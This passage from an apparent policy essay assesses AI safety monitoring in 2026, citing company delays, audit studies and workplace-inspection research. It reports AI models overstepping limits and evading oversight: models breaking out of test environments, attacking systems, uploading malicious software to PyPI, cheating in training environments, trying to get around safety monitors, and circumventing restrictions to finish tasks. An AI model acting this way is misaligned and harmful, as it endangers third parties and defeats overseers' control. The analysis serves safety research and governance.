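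OpenAI delayed an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, for a different reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability, so the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The model came out in September.

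Test results contributed to one delay and one cancellation within two months. This is good evidence that measurement can change decisions even in a competitive market. But OpenAI wrote the tests, set the standard and judged the results. Outsiders know about the model it shelved, but not how many it released after a borderline result. Some of the stricter rules came only after a real attack on another company.

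Anthropic's misalignment rating is a weaker example. In February, its *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In August, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the individual claims in the August report still implied a very low risk, and that Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

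Anthropic deserves credit for revising its public assessment in response to bad news, but the new rating does not appear to have changed any decisions. Anthropic says it never intended to release the stronger model it was keeping for internal use, and staff continued to use that model heavily for coding and other work.

The break-ins had clearer effects than the change in rating. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some high-risk training environments. A rating would be more useful if the company wrote down in advance what each level required, because someone could then check whether moving from "very low" to "low" had led to the promised response.

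### Whether companies keep their promises

One shelved model doesn't show how reliably companies act on what they find. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

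The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security that says nothing about it would score zero for protecting its model weights. Missing evidence is ambiguous here, as it was under New York City's audit law. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much outsiders can verify than of how many promises companies broke.

A company's safety policy can also be too weak even if the company follows it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even a company that complied perfectly with the best of these policies would leave out much of what the researchers considered good practice.

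Mowshowitz thinks companies take their policies seriously but not literally. He expects a developer to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but to respond to an obvious danger that its thresholds don't cover. He would still prefer companies to keep to the thresholds they set, even when doing so has downsides, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why a particular crossing shouldn't count.

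This reading fits both the shelved release and Anthropic's decision to declare its disputed research threshold met without promising to slow down. It also means that outsiders have to rely on managers' judgement when thresholds were supposed to constrain that judgement.

### Whether the problems became rarer

Anthropic has published some evidence on the final link. In a simulated version of one of its hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was roughly 30%.

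That is a large fall, but the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Claude Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of this kind, so almost any other model would look better beside it. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world, where a 30% rate would be alarming.

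The public figures for OpenAI are even harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, at 0.8%. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's rate in the same scenarios, nobody can tell how large a problem OpenAI fixed.

A company can also reduce the number of incidents without changing the tendency behind them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on long tasks and failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited internal use and paused access. It then used them to build new evaluations and improve its safeguards.

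Mowshowitz praised the pause and OpenAI's openness about it, but argued that a model that will get around its restrictions to complete a task remains fundamentally misaligned, even if OpenAI has blocked the routes it used. The new evaluations could show whether he is right, if some of them test situations unlike those OpenAI has already fixed.

The best comparison so far comes from an experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated, or could have. In simulated security scenarios, the trained model was prone to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

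The before-and-after comparison makes it much easier to attribute the difference to the faulty environments. Finding and removing them is one of the main purposes of Anthropic's training monitors. In February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of its production environments and readmitted them only after they were fixed.

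The experiment therefore suggests that acting on these warnings prevents some serious misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much, because the researchers used a concentrated set of bad environments. A normal training run with poor monitoring would mix good and bad environments, so the effect would probably be smaller.

Developers could get better evidence of whether monitoring works when they introduce a new monitor. If they can't install it for every team at once, they could choose at random which teams get it first. Reviewers would then read equal-sized random samples of agents' work from both groups, without knowing which group each sample came from. Comparing the number of alerts would be misleading, because a better monitor catches more misbehaviour.

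### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have run stronger tests of inspection outside AI. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or a company's chance of survival. Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were already becoming safer for some other reason.

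All four links were in place. Inspectors looked for hazards, reported them to an authority that could impose penalties, and required employers to correct them. The researchers could count injuries from workers' compensation claims, which didn't depend on the inspectors' reports. AI regulators could copy much of this, including the random selection and the separate measure of harm.

Monitoring AI is unlikely to have as large an effect as inspecting factories. A factory inspector often knows what a dangerous machine looks like, and the machine may stay the same for years. AI systems change within months, their failures are less familiar, and an agent may be able to interfere with its own monitoring.

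Serious AI incidents are also too rare for a study like California's. A comparison of two equal groups would need about 1,700 incidents in the group without inspections to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9.4% fall in incidents, assuming incidents are independent. OpenAI had disclosed 19 by mid-October 2026. Researchers would have to study more common events, such as attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, and find out whether these predict serious harm.

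Another experiment tested how to make auditors more honest. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

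Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution. This strongly supports letting a regulator choose and pay AI auditors. But an AI audit is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so the change might have less effect on AI developers.

Studies of certification have weaker designs because companies choose whether to seek a certificate. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

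A standard aimed directly at safety seems to improve it more. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses after certification to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard. No comparable study has yet measured how ISO/IEC 42001 affects safety, and its effect may depend on how demanding each organisation's own objectives are.

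### Three views of what monitoring is for

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor AI so they could act in time. The best argument for their view is that almost every other safety measure depends on measurement. A rule that stops development at a certain capability is useless if nobody can tell when a model has reached that point. Anthropic supports an agreement among developers to pace their progress, and each developer would need proof that the others were complying.

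On this view, monitoring need only give someone with authority enough time and evidence to reduce risk, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If findings routinely arrive months late, as they did with the break-ins, decision-makers need either wider safety margins or limits that don't depend on a warning.

Others see monitoring as a substitute for limits. Fixed limits can block harmless systems along with dangerous ones, and they go out of date quickly, as training-compute thresholds do. Some failures appear only in use, even after careful testing. If a monitor can block a harmful action before it takes effect, a company can benefit from a model it doesn't fully trust. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

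This is a good argument for using monitoring instead of strict limits when mistakes are easy to reverse, such as faulty edits to a document with a saved copy. The argument is much weaker when harm happens quickly. In one of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, so a monitor that alerted staff the next morning would have been too late to prevent the harm.

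Replacing limits with monitoring also assumes that companies can see what their models are doing. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. If he is right, a company should restrict a model's access when it can no longer monitor the model reliably. Monitoring could then replace some limits, but companies would still need to limit the use of models that are too hard to monitor.

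Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on societal resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will do more to set the pace of AI's effects.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models offer some of the best evidence for their view. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and systems that required no login, so ordinary security measures could have prevented much of the damage. PyPI's security system removed the malicious software automatically, while Anthropic learned of the upload only when it reviewed old transcripts. Defences like these also work against criminals and open-weight models that no developer is monitoring.

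Resilience also has limits. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which even a careful organisation could have had. Society can't recover from every harm, and hospitals and utilities can't fix every weakness at once. They need to know what the latest models can do to decide what to fix first and how quickly.
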